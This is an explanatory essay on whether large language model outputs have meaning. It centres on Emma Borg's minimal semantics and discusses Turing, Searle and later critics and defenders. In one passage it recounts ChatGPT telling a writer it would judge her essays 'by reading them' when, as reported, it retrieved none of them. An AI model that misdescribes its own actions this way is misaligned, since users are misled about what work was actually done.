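# Emma Borg on whether the outputs of large language models have meaning

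## What is being asked when we ask whether a chatbot's words mean anything?

Emma Borg, a British philosopher of language, has written about whether a chatbot's text has meaning. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and usually trained further to answer users. She thinks the sentences are meaningful but that people should not trust the model as a partner in conversation. Other philosophers and linguists reject one or the other of these claims, and some of the disagreement arises because they have different questions in mind.

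Borg has been a professor at the Institute of Philosophy, University of London, since January 2024, after more than twenty-five years at the University of Reading. She works on the philosophy of language, the philosophy of mind and business ethics. Two of her books, *Minimal Semantics* (2004) and *Pursuing Meaning* (2012), are about the literal meaning of sentences. A third, *Acting for Reasons* (2024), defends the common-sense idea that people mostly act for reasons, and in 2025 she and Sarah Fisher published *A Very Short Introduction to Meaning*. She discusses LLMs in a paper for the journal *Inquiry*, "LLMs, Turing tests and Chinese rooms", and more briefly in a November 2024 interview in Tartu, published as *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures* (Mölder 2025).

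### Three questions about one sentence

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain and the reply "Madrid is the capital of Spain" appears on the screen. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the model computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word given the text so far, adds a probable one, and repeats this with the longer text. Developers first train it to do this on a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. They then train it on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing it.

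One can ask at least three things about the reply:

- Does the sentence mean something?
- Does the model mean something by it, as a geography teacher would who said the same words to a class?
- Does the model have internal states that are about Madrid?

Whether a chatbot means anything by its words and whether the words themselves have meaning are questions that can have different answers. A Spanish phrasebook may contain the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The book means nothing by it, but nobody concludes that the sentence is gibberish. The phrasebook is an easy case because a person wrote it and meant the sentence to be useful. No person composed the chatbot's reply, which makes the question about the sentence harder here than it looks.

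A University of Reading post on ChatGPT similarly separates the questions of whether ChatGPT believes or intends anything, whether it understands what it writes, and whether it can use words meaningfully. Its author largely assumes that language models have no mental lives, but does not think this settles the last question.

### Being about something

Intentionality is the philosophers' term for the property of being about something. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) give the example of a belief about an iceberg, which has this property although the iceberg itself does not. Sentences, maps and photographs have it too. What a belief or sentence is about need not exist, since people have had beliefs about Poseidon. Speaks (2007) points out in *Intentionality* that intending to do something is only one of many mental states with this property, and has no special place among them.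 An LLM with a state that represented Madrid as a capital would therefore have an intentional state, even if it had no plans.

A road sign that reads "Madrid 40 km" is about Madrid because of the people who put it up, the drivers who read it, and the conventions for writing and arrows that they share. Content that depends on the minds, uses or conventions of others is called derived content. A driver's belief that Madrid lies ahead seems to have original content, which does not depend on others in this way. The belief is about Madrid whether or not anyone else interprets it so. According to Speaks, most recent theorists have looked for original content in thought and hoped to use it to explain the content of language and maps.

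Derived content is still content, so showing that an LLM's output has only derived content does not show that the output is meaningless. A road sign can give the wrong distance to Madrid, but a meaningless piece of metal could not be wrong about anything. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* takes a similar position, arguing that even if the models fail the conditions for having thoughts, it is a mistake to infer from this that their outputs mean nothing.

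Dennett and Haugeland describe a machine that comes close to a chatbot. Take an encyclopedia, put its contents into a computer and let people type in questions. Naive users might believe that they were communicating with another person, but on the familiar view the machine would still be a tool, and whatever its answers were about would be a by-product of the way people use it. (An LLM is less like a reference book than this machine is, since it also produces sentences that appear nowhere in its training text.)

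The entry goes on to question the familiar view, which it describes as a persuasive theme that is not really an argument. It illustrates the theme with a vending machine built to accept American quarters. If the machine is moved to Panama, where a local coin has the same weight and size, the physical state that used to register a quarter correctly now counts as an error when a quarter goes in. This is a clear case of derived content, because the state's content changed with the owners' purposes while the machine's internal workings stayed the same. But the entry also recommends denying that the content of human mental states is original in any deep sense, and a reader who accepts this can no longer dismiss a machine's states simply because their content depends on something outside them. The distinction between original and derived content is still useful for stating the positions on LLMs,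 though it is itself in dispute.

### What a sentence means and what a speaker means

Sentence meaning is what a sentence literally means in a language, given its words and grammar. Speaker meaning is what a speaker intends to communicate by uttering it on a particular occasion. The two are usually similar, but in the Tartu interview Borg retells a case from the philosopher Charles Travis in which they differ. She is making tea and asks whether there is any milk. Her host replies that there is milk in the fridge, but she finds only a small puddle of it on the bottom shelf. Borg argues that the host's sentence was literally true, although the host led her to expect milk fit for tea and there was none. Travis concludes instead that what the host said was false, and Borg developed her own theory of meaning partly in response to such cases.

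Speaker meaning depends on the speaker's mind in a way that may rule out LLMs from the start. On the best-known account, which Speaks traces to the philosopher Paul Grice, what a speaker means depends on the beliefs that the speaker intends to produce in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that very intention. To have this communicative intention when saying "Madrid is the capital of Spain", a speaker needs a grasp of other people's minds as well as a view about Madrid. If the model has no such intentions, then by Grice's standard it means nothing by the sentence. Theories of language differ on whether the sentence itself would also lose its meaning.

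An assertion is a speech act that presents some content as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. So a sentence can have meaning even when nobody is asserting it, as with the lines of a play.

### Turing's imitation game

Arguments about machines and meaning long predate LLMs, and Borg frames her discussion with two of the most famous. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" and found it too unclear to answer. Relying on the ordinary use of the words would turn the question into an opinion poll, which he thought absurd, so he proposed a game instead.

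In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room, knowing them only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Insisting that she is the woman does little good, since the man can say the same. The answers are typed so that the players' voices don't identify them. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. Later writers usually describe a simpler version, in which the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

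The typed exchange separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so that a machine does not lose because it lacks human skin. The interrogator may raise almost any subject. Turing's example questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. His sample answer to the sum comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is 100 too low, an error that does not hurt a player's chances of passing for human.

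Turing saw that a machine might think in a way so unlike a person's that it would lose the game, and he called this a very strong objection. He replied that we needn't worry about it if some machine does play well. Success in the game therefore counts in a machine's favour, even though failure proves little. How strongly it counts depends on the test conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* stresses that the interrogator knows one of the players is a machine, and that a fair test needs many trials. It is much easier to fool a few unsuspecting people, as simple programs did in the 1960s.

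Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Programs at the end of the century fell far short of that, but Millière and Buckner report that LLMs reliably pass short controlled Turing tests, and Borg told Mölder that they "absolutely pass". The open question is whether passing gives anyone a good reason to treat the machine as a thinker.

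Turing also wanted to allow for machines whose builders had developed them largely by experiment and so could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. LLMs fit this description fairly well. Borg calls them black-box systems and says that we do not know what their internal states represent. Researchers have made some progress, such as finding the parts of a network that make verbs agree with their subjects, but they are a long way from a full account. Those who rely on behaviour can therefore argue that it is the best evidence available, though their opponents reply that it is the wrong kind of evidence.

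### Searle's Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle gave that reply its classic form in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued against the claim that a program literally understands a story if it can answer questions about it. Some enthusiasts had made this claim about programs developed by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader will say no, although the story never mentions it, and Schank's programs could print the same answer.

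Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols across the batches and for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and they call the rules the program and the symbols he hands back answers. In time he follows the rules so well that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. To an outsider the two sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English ones. Since he has done everything that a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

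The first reply Searle considers is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the stacks of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know that the story was about hamburgers. This answer is less decisive than Searle supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts a counter-example from the philosopher David Cole, who imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons might find it incredible that together they produce someone who understands English, but they would be wrong. A lack of understanding in whatever carries out the steps may therefore be poor evidence that the whole process produces none.

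Searle's wider claim is that a program manipulates symbols by their form, and that form alone never yields content. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to produce real understanding. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, but he denies that anything thinks merely because it runs the right program. It follows that no performance, however good, can show by itself that a computer understands. He meant the argument to cover every program, so it would not have mattered to him that an LLM acquires its numerical settings through training, whereas Schank's programmers wrote out their rules.

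Searle adds that any intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of the people who program it and use it. In the terms introduced above, its content is at most derived. The sheets of paper that come out of the room still have Chinese sentences on them, which the people outside read without difficulty. Searle grants that programmers and readers use a computer's symbols to stand for things in the world. He does write that the symbols symbolise nothing, but his considered statement is that they have no interpretation as far as the computer is concerned. His thought experiment is about whether the man or the machine understands, and Turing's game is about whether a machine thinks. Neither was designed to find out whether a sentence can have a meaning when the thing that produced it has no mind.

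In the interview Borg contrasts Turing's approach, on which good enough behaviour justifies treating a system as having intentions and meaning things, with Searle's, on which something will always be missing, however good the behaviour becomes. In an abstract on the philosophy index PhilPeople, she complains that debates about LLMs "struggle to move beyond" this opposition. They struggle because a more fluent model gives Turing's followers more of the evidence they asked for, while Searle's followers have rejected that kind of evidence since 1980. In the *Inquiry* paper, Borg proposes examining the features that sceptics about LLMs believe give words their meaning, to see whether this can move the debate forward.

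## What does Borg say, and what theory of language stands behind it?

Borg makes her clearest statement about chatbots near the end of the Tartu interview. She told Mölder that, for now, people should certainly think of an LLM's outputs as meaningful, because they are "well-constructed outputs in a recognised, meaningful natural language". She added that the models pay attention to syntax and context and produce appropriate, well-formed sentences. Her reason is that English sentences have meanings and the chatbot prints English sentences. She does not appeal to anything the model believes, wants or understands, and she does not use the terms "original content" and "derived content".

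The remark about syntax is an empirical claim, and there is good evidence for it. Millière and Buckner describe a test in which researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour "is". Many experiments of this kind suggest that modern models are sensitive to the structure of the sentence. In one study, researchers trained models only on text in which each subject stood next to its verb, and the models still got the agreement right when many words separated the two.

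Borg is much less definite about the models themselves. She leaves open whether we should treat them as intentional systems, as things that mean or represent anything, as agents, or as entities that deserve moral consideration. She regards the models as black boxes, though experiments can settle small points about how they work inside. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, the model became worse at making verbs agree, which is strong evidence that it had been using that information. But a state that keeps track of plurals is still very different from a belief about something in the world, such as Madrid.

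An earlier remark of Borg's suggests that an ability to track what is likely to come next would not settle the matter. In an interview with Richard Marshall from around 2018, several years before ChatGPT, she discussed mirror neurons, which fire both when someone performs an action and when they see another person perform it. Some scientists had claimed that these cells give us access to other people's intentions. Borg suggested that they may only store information about which action is likely to come next, for example that a person who grasps a cup will probably lift it to their face. She said that a system with no intentional states could do this kind of statistical tracking, and that it would not be enough for understanding what others are trying to communicate.

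Although next-word prediction looks like the same sort of thing, Borg does not deny outright that LLMs have intentional states, and it would be too quick to deny it on that basis. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that LLMs only predict words from the fact that developers first trained them to do so. A system can acquire other abilities while learning to predict well, and researchers need experiments on the trained model to find out which ones it has acquired.

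Borg's *Inquiry* paper, going by its abstract on PhilPeople, is about the features that sceptics think ground meaning. Intentions are the obvious example. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intentions and that LLMs cannot plausibly have them. Once a sceptic names the missing feature, one can ask whether LLMs lack it and whether ordinary sentences need it to be meaningful. Borg has worked on a version of the second question since *Minimal Semantics*.

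### What a theory of meaning is for

Borg made up the sentence "Every evening my pet chinchilla likes to eat seven blueberries" for Marshall, guessing that readers would never have seen it before but would still understand it. They could not do this by looking it up on a mental list of sentences and their meanings. There are far too many sentences for that, since a speaker can always make a longer one by adding another "the father of". A list also would not explain why anyone who understands "Marge loves Homer" also understands "Homer loves Marge". Borg follows the American philosopher Donald Davidson in concluding that a theory of meaning must be compositional, which means that it must derive the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words and the way they are put together.

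Borg asks little of a theory of meaning. She wants it to capture the information in our minds that lets us understand a language, and she accepts that findings in psychology could count against her version. She does not think such a theory has to tell us what exists or how we know about it. More controversially, she thinks it does not have to explain how people communicate, which also takes other skills.

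Two consequences for chatbots follow, although Borg does not draw them in either interview. First, LLMs regularly produce sentences that nobody has written before, and on a compositional theory a new sentence gets its meaning from its words and grammar, so nobody needs to have meant it first. Second, the theory describes what a person has to know to understand a sentence, so who or what produced the sentence does not seem to matter.

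### Milk in the fridge

Borg defines minimal semantics as the view that every well-formed declarative sentence has a content that can be true or false, and that the sentence's words and structure fully determine this content. She therefore counts the host's sentence in Travis's example as true, since its content is only that there is milk in the fridge, and a puddle of milk is enough to make that true. The suggestion that the milk is usable in tea belongs to pragmatics, the study of what people convey by using sentences in particular situations.

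Contextualists, including Travis, count that suggestion as part of what the host literally said. Their view is attractive because the guest would feel misinformed, even if the host pointed to the puddle. But suppose someone cleaning the kitchen asks whether the fridge still needs a wipe. "There is milk in the fridge" would be a good answer, and the puddle would make it true. A contextualist can say that the same words expressed a falsehood to the guest and a truth to the cleaner. Borg can reply that they expressed the same truth to both, and that only the cleaner learned what she needed to know.

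Her main argument against the contextualists is that they have no good way to limit how much context adds to literal content. Someone who says "John's cart is red" might convey that the cart John is pushing is the same colour as a Ferrari. Everyone agrees that the comparison with a Ferrari is not part of the literal content. But if "the cart John is pushing" is part of it, it is hard to say why "the cart John is currently pushing outside the mall" is not. Borg concludes that once a theory admits any context that the words themselves do not require, it cannot exclude the rest, and a systematic account of meaning becomes impossible.

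A contextualist might answer that a blurred distinction can still be useful. Borg herself accepts one, between the slightly enriched content a speaker conveys and the further things the speaker merely implies. But she counts both as pragmatic, so the blur does not affect her account of literal meaning.

Borg names two main objections to her own view. One is that some well-formed sentences seem incomplete. "Jill is ready" leaves out what Jill is ready for, and it is hard to say whether the sentence is true until we know. Borg maintains that such sentences do express complete contents. The other objection is that literal contents have no use in a theory of language. Nobody who says "There is nothing to eat," for example, means that there is no food anywhere.

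Borg came to think that this second objection is what really puts people off. She replies that people rely on literal content whenever they ask what a speaker is strictly committed to, as when they distinguish lying from misleading. When she told her children to give some of the cake to their brother, they would offer him a crumb. They knew what she wanted, and the joke depended on the difference between that and what she had said. This seems a good answer to the charge that literal contents are useless, but it helps less with "Jill is ready", where the difficulty is saying what the literal content is.

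The dispute affects how easily one can find meaning in a chatbot's output. If literal content depends on the purposes of the people talking, somebody must have those purposes, and it is unclear whether the model has any. A contextualist could rely on the user's purposes alone, so contextualism does not imply that the outputs are meaningless. Under Borg's theory, one can identify the literal meaning without deciding whether the model has purposes.

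Borg also holds that the literal content of a sentence is a claim about the world, which is true or false independently of how a particular speaker is using the sentence. Noam Chomsky and others argue instead that the study of meaning should be limited to the speaker's mind, because words do not pick out well-defined things in the world. Chomsky's example is "London", which stands for an area of land in one sentence and for its inhabitants in another. Borg replies that Chomsky sets the standard for real objects too high, and that a thing can depend on human interests and still be real. On her view, calling a chatbot's sentence about London meaningful implies that it can be true or false depending on what London itself is like.

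### Intentions at the start of a language

Borg does not believe that language could exist without minds. She told Marshall that the written shape "dog" means dog only because beings with intentions have a practice of using it to stand for dogs. But she thinks that once such a practice exists, sentences have meanings that do not depend on what their current users have in mind. She describes understanding a language as a matter of "word-reading and not mind-reading". If she says "Current political relations between the US and North Korea are strained", a hearer can recover the literal content without knowing what thoughts led her to say it.

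This separates her from the stronger forms of intention-based semantics, the programme inspired by Grice that explains linguistic meaning through speakers' intentions. Borg wrote the chapter on this programme for *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Language*. She told Marshall that the philosopher Stephen Neale gives intentions an absolutely crucial role and that she is less committed. She also said that the precise role of intentions and conventions is still open to debate, so she does not claim a full account of how a practice gives words their meanings.

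The American philosopher Ruth Millikan does offer such an account. She analyses a word's meaning through the function that has kept the word in use. We might say, for example, that "milk" has survived because it has so often helped people direct each other to milk. The word's history then supplies its meaning, so a speaker does not have to supply it on each occasion. In an abstract on PhilPeople, Borg calls Millikan's account of content compelling and comprehensive and says that it has significant repercussions for recent debates about language. Her praise does not necessarily mean that she agrees with the account, but it fits well with her own view that past practice matters and the current speaker's state of mind does not.

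Marshall also asked Borg about a case much like a chatbot, in which a computer with no intentional states generates what look like English sentences on a lifeless planet that nobody can ever reach. Borg answered that the computer would not be producing meaning. If the wind on such a planet blew the sand into the shape of the word "dog", it would be only a shape. The computer is more systematic than the wind, but she did not think this was enough. Even if it printed "dog" whenever a dog was present, the two would be related only causally, like the petrol in a tank and the reading on the gauge. The printed word would gain meaning when someone took it to represent the dog.

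This seems to contradict what she said in Tartu about six years later. She says that the chatbot's sentences have meaning, though it may have no more intentional states than Marshall's computer. Two differences between them could explain the apparent contradiction, though she mentions neither in the interviews. A chatbot learns from text that people wrote as part of the practice of using English, whereas Marshall did not say where his computer got its sentences. People also read what a chatbot prints.

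It matters which of these differences makes the outputs meaningful. Suppose a chatbot writes a summary overnight and someone deletes the file without opening it. The summary was meaningful if a connection to English speakers' practice is enough, but not if someone has to take the words to represent something. Borg's reason in Tartu fits the first answer, since she appealed to the language the sentences belong to and not to their readers. Her reply to Marshall fits the second better. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) raise a question that both answers have to address: whether the output is a genuine sentence of English or only a string of characters that resembles one. Borg takes it for granted that the outputs are genuine sentences when she claims that they belong to a natural language.

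### "That bottle" and "I"

Demonstratives such as "that bottle" and indexicals such as "I" and "today" are harder for minimal semantics to explain than words like "milk" and "fridge", because they seem to get part of their meaning from the situation in which someone uses them. If you say "that bottle" in front of a row of bottles, I seem to need to know which one you intended before I can identify what you are talking about. The literal content would then depend on the speaker's state of mind, which Borg's theory was supposed to avoid. She worked mostly on these expressions as a graduate student, and she told Mölder that this appears to pose a challenge for minimalism and that thinking about it led her towards the philosophy of mind.

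In her theory, context can affect literal content only where a word's own meaning calls for it, and only in ways that follow rules. She told Marshall that "I" is such a word, because its entry in the mental dictionary specifies that the content needs a referent from the context. The simple rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking seems to be enough here, and a hearer can apply it without guessing at anyone's intentions. No equally simple rule picks one bottle out of a row. Borg calls the question of which expressions are sensitive to context a minefield.

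She does not apply any of this to chatbots in the interviews, but an exchange that Stone and Stojnić discuss can illustrate it. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It told her to send over "those pieces", and when she asked how it would know which were the strongest, it replied, "I'll know by reading them". Stone and Stojnić point out that we naturally take "those pieces" and "them" to refer to Guinzburg's essays. We can do this without considering the model's mind, because the essays were already the topic of the conversation. The theory might need only a rule that links such words to something already mentioned. LLMs also track these links well, for instance between "it" and "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

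The reference of "that" is harder to determine when the earlier text does not settle it. A user might upload a photograph of five similar bottles, and the chatbot might reply, "That bottle is cracked." If only an intention can determine which bottle the sentence is about, and the model has no intentions, then the sentence makes no definite claim, even though it is good English. Perhaps something else could determine the bottle, such as the part of the photograph that caused the model to produce the word "cracked". Borg's comparison with the petrol gauge suggests that she would not consider a causal link enough by itself. But she was talking there about signs outside any practice of using them, whereas "that" is an English word with an established use, so it is hard to be sure what she would say.

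The rule for "I" is clear enough, but it needs a speaker. When ChatGPT printed "I'll know by reading them", the word might have referred to the trained model, to the copy of it handling Guinzburg's conversation, or to the character the company had trained it to present. The sentence seems to have been false on any of these readings, since Stone and Stojnić report that the system did not retrieve her essays. But perhaps nothing in the exchange counted as a speaker. In that case "I" referred to nothing, much as it refers to nothing in the phrasebook sentence "I am a vegetarian" before any traveller has used it. We understand that sentence even though it is not yet about anyone.

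Whether a chatbot's "I" sentences can be true or false may depend on whether a model can be a speaker, which is close to the questions about agency that Borg leaves open. Sentences like "Madrid is the capital of Spain" do not raise this problem, but chatbots often talk about themselves.

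## Can the outputs mean something if the model intends nothing?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the most direct challenge to Borg's claim. They argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that LLMs cannot plausibly have them. If both premises are true, a chatbot's outputs mean nothing, even when they are grammatical.

Several other philosophers and linguists agree that LLMs may have no intentions but think the outputs can get their meaning from something else. One of them, Jumbly Grindrod, wrote *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, which draws on Borg's earlier work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not mention her, and none of the other accounts builds on what she has said about LLMs, so the replies one can make on her behalf are not ones she has given.

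### Which kind of bat?

Suppose Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for a flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her listeners will naturally think she is talking about that, and on their reading what she says is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye nevertheless expect most people to judge that she said something false. The listeners' interpretation was reasonable but wrong, so something about Sita must settle what "bat" meant, and the obvious candidate is her intention.

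If a chatbot prints the same sentence without intending either meaning, nothing seems to settle which one the sentence has. The same problem arises with words like "tall", which need a comparison. A boy of 130 centimetres is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being.

This doesn't apply to unambiguous sentences, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a more general argument that does. Marks and sounds have meaning only by convention, and conventions vary. The "boot" in "There is something in the boot" is footwear in Canadian English but can be the luggage space of a car in British English. On their view, the speaker's intention determines which conventions she is using. She cannot choose freely, since in Toronto she has no reason to expect anyone to take "boot" to mean part of a car. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would mean something else in endless other possible languages, so they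 argue that every sentence needs an intention to determine which language it is in.

To have the intentions in question, a speaker need not think about conventions or even have the concept of one. It is enough that her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that LLMs have even this much. Software first splits the text into pieces, which often do not match whole words, and gives each piece a number. The network processes only these numbers, and developers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans. They conclude that nothing in the network could encode the fact that the numbers stand for words, let alone that some of the words stand for animals.

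Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever meaning it has, but that is true only of the first step. Grindrod explains that modern LLMs then recompute each word's representation using the words around it, so "bat" gets different numbers in a text about caves than in a text about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that any set of numbers is open to many interpretations, but they then have to rely on that general argument, because the model does separate the two uses of "bat".

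### Meaning by pretence

People learn things from chatbots, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to explain how anyone could learn from meaningless text. They imagine an ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell out the sentence about the bat. Sita may read it automatically and think of one kind of bat or the other. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result ersatz meaning, and think that chatbot outputs have no other kind. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly, a chatbot may reply, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Nothing makes "bat" refer to the animal here, but a reader who supposes that it does gets a relevant answer and learns something true.

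That explains why we choose the reading we do, but not why that reading is so often true, and we don't learn facts about animals from ants' trails. The most obvious explanation is that the people who wrote the training text used "bat" to say true things about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this and still deny that the output means anything, but they have then admitted that the output is systematically connected to meaningful human sentences, and the ant's trail has no such connection.

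A defender of minimal semantics can respond to the ambiguity by noting that English has two words spelled "bat", and therefore two sentences spelled "A bat is stuck in the window", each with its own literal content. A string that could be either sentence is at worst unsettled between two meanings, not meaningless. The defender can answer the general argument with a point Grindrod cites from Borg's 2008 work, that people may need intentions to set up a convention but not to follow it.

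A defender of this reply must explain what makes the chatbot's output English, if intentions do not, and what made Sita's sentence one about an animal. If it was her intention, the meaning of a chatbot's many ambiguous sentences remains unsettled. If readers settle the meaning, the view becomes hard to distinguish from ersatz meaning. Minimal semantics assigns a content to each sentence, but it does not determine which of two sentences a string of letters is.

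### Words with a history

Grindrod separates theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how words get their meaning. Philosophers had mostly applied theories of mental content to LLMs. Grindrod thinks that LLMs fail by that standard, but that a question about language calls for a theory of word meaning, because speakers join a system of meanings that already exists.

The British philosopher Gareth Evans described one part of that system. Each name belongs to a practice in which people associate a body of information with the name's bearer. Producers can recognise the bearer and add new information, while consumers only pick up what producers have put into circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we still refer to him when we use it. On Grindrod's proposal, an LLM is a consumer of every name it uses. It depends on people who have dealt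 with the things themselves, as we do when we use the name "Aristotle".

Evans also required the speaker to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because different people can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object, as they do to a similar proposal by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. They cite an example from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. She is no longer referring to the emperor, since she does not intend to use the name as others did. The example shows that an intention can take a speaker out of a practice. It is less clear whether she needs another intention to stay in it, and a system without intentions has not left the practice in this way.

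Grindrod's other model is Millikan's account of words in terms of their functions. A word keeps its function even when it fails to perform it, as a heart does when it stops pumping. A particular use of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps to explain why the word has appeared again. The ant's trail is a coincidence, so function does not help to explain it, but function does help to explain an LLM's words, because the LLM learned where to put them from an enormous record of people using words for their purposes. Grindrod would exclude a crude program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one, because it picks up too little of why people use the words they do. The difference between such a program and an LLM is a matter of degree, and Grindrod admits that function enters the explanation differently for LLMs than for people.

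Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe step by step how a new sentence could inherit its meaning. They begin with the hypothesis that an LLM is a cultural technology like a printing press and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copies still refers to him, because a causal chain leads back to an author who used the name.

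An LLM also writes sentences that nobody has written before, so Lederman and Mahowald consider a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. From "Shakespeare was born in 1564" it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and therefore meaningful. The words inherit their meanings from earlier uses, and the sentence inherits its structure from the original. If a program that draws single words at random produced the Shakespeare sentence by luck, they would say that each word had a meaning but the whole sentence did not, since only chance had put the words together. They think an LLM's sentences are meaningful as wholes because LLMs are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Whether a model produces intelligible text or gibberish depends on which it was trained on.

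Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model is sensitive only to statistical patterns. They imagine a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If people had written the training text in that language, with the same patterns, the model would have turned out identical. This seems right, but a photocopier would also make the same marks whether the page was in English or in that language, and they accept that photocopies are meaningful. Someone who believes in inheritance can say that the model's outputs would then have had the other language's meanings. The example shows that the model cannot detect what its words mean, but the words could still mean something.

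### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald raise a harder problem for inheritance. They asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, attacked the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, nobody had used the name for him in the training data, so it had no earlier reference to inherit.

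Perhaps some human intention filled the gap. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training may have supplied it, but models without that training also produce apparently meaningful text and could probably do the task.
- The developers may have had a general intention, like that of a thermometer maker who means every reading to stand for a temperature. But another team could have built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are.
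- The user may have intended the name to stand for whomever the text described. But the request might have reached the model by chance, in a stream of random prompts.
- Readers may give the name its reference. But if frogs evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could learn about the next day's weather from them, and the croak would still not be an English word.

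Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model itself may have had the intention. On a view called interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. The system need not be conscious. If the view is correct and LLMs meet this condition, the model intended to refer to Robespierre and named him much as a person would. They treat the invented names as some evidence for this. They also have some sympathy with the opposite response, that most LLM text inherits its meaning but the invented names mean nothing.

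The sentence is well constructed, but no convention of English links the name "Marion Starlight" to Robespierre, so Borg's reason for calling outputs meaningful does not directly apply. But English speakers have a general practice of introducing names. Someone can say "Let's call the author of this pamphlet Marion Starlight", and from then on the name stands for that person. The user's request set up an arrangement of this kind, and the facts in the reply pick out Robespierre.

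The convention therefore covers the case if something counts as introducing the name. Borg traces such practices to beings with intentions, so she would most naturally say that the user introduced it. Once the user asks where Marion Starlight was born, a person is using the name for Robespierre, and the chatbot's later uses can inherit their reference from that use. When the prompt is random and nobody reads the answer, she could say that the name refers to no one. This would be awkward for minimal semantics, since a grammatical declarative sentence would seem to lack a complete content.

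Stone and Stojnić think intentions are irrelevant. They imagine a friend who plays the same game with Paul Barras in mind, muddles the history and produces the same text, and they judge that the text is still about Robespierre. That is plausible for a game in which the description is supposed to identify the person, but ordinary naming seems different. Parents who announce the name of "our daughter, born on Tuesday" have still named their own daughter if she was in fact born on Monday.

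### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot talk is meaningful, meaningful talk requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Defenders of chatbots who reject the third claim have to revise our idea of a mind. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, arguing that it is false of people too.

Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" instead. She loses the point because what she said was false. Her answer still had a meaning, although she never intended to say "rats". Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child and sends it to a nurse by mistake. A nurse who then tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed the message.

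Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the contestant and the doctor did at least intend to say something. The examples show that what a speaker's words mean on an occasion can differ from what the speaker intended, but not that there can be meaning where there was never any intention. Stone and Stojnić therefore also need to explain what makes an output a particular word.

They take it from psychological models of speech. On these models, a concept activates several related entries in a speaker's mental dictionary, and the most active entry controls the rest of the process. Sometimes the wrong entry is the most active, and the speaker says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". Stone and Stojnić hold that the most active entry determines which word the speaker has produced. An entry is for a particular word because of its history. "Racket" in the sporting sense goes back through French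 and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" in the sense of noise began as an imitation of the sound. This would also explain why Sita's sentence was false, whatever her listeners supposed, since her most active entry was the one for the animal.

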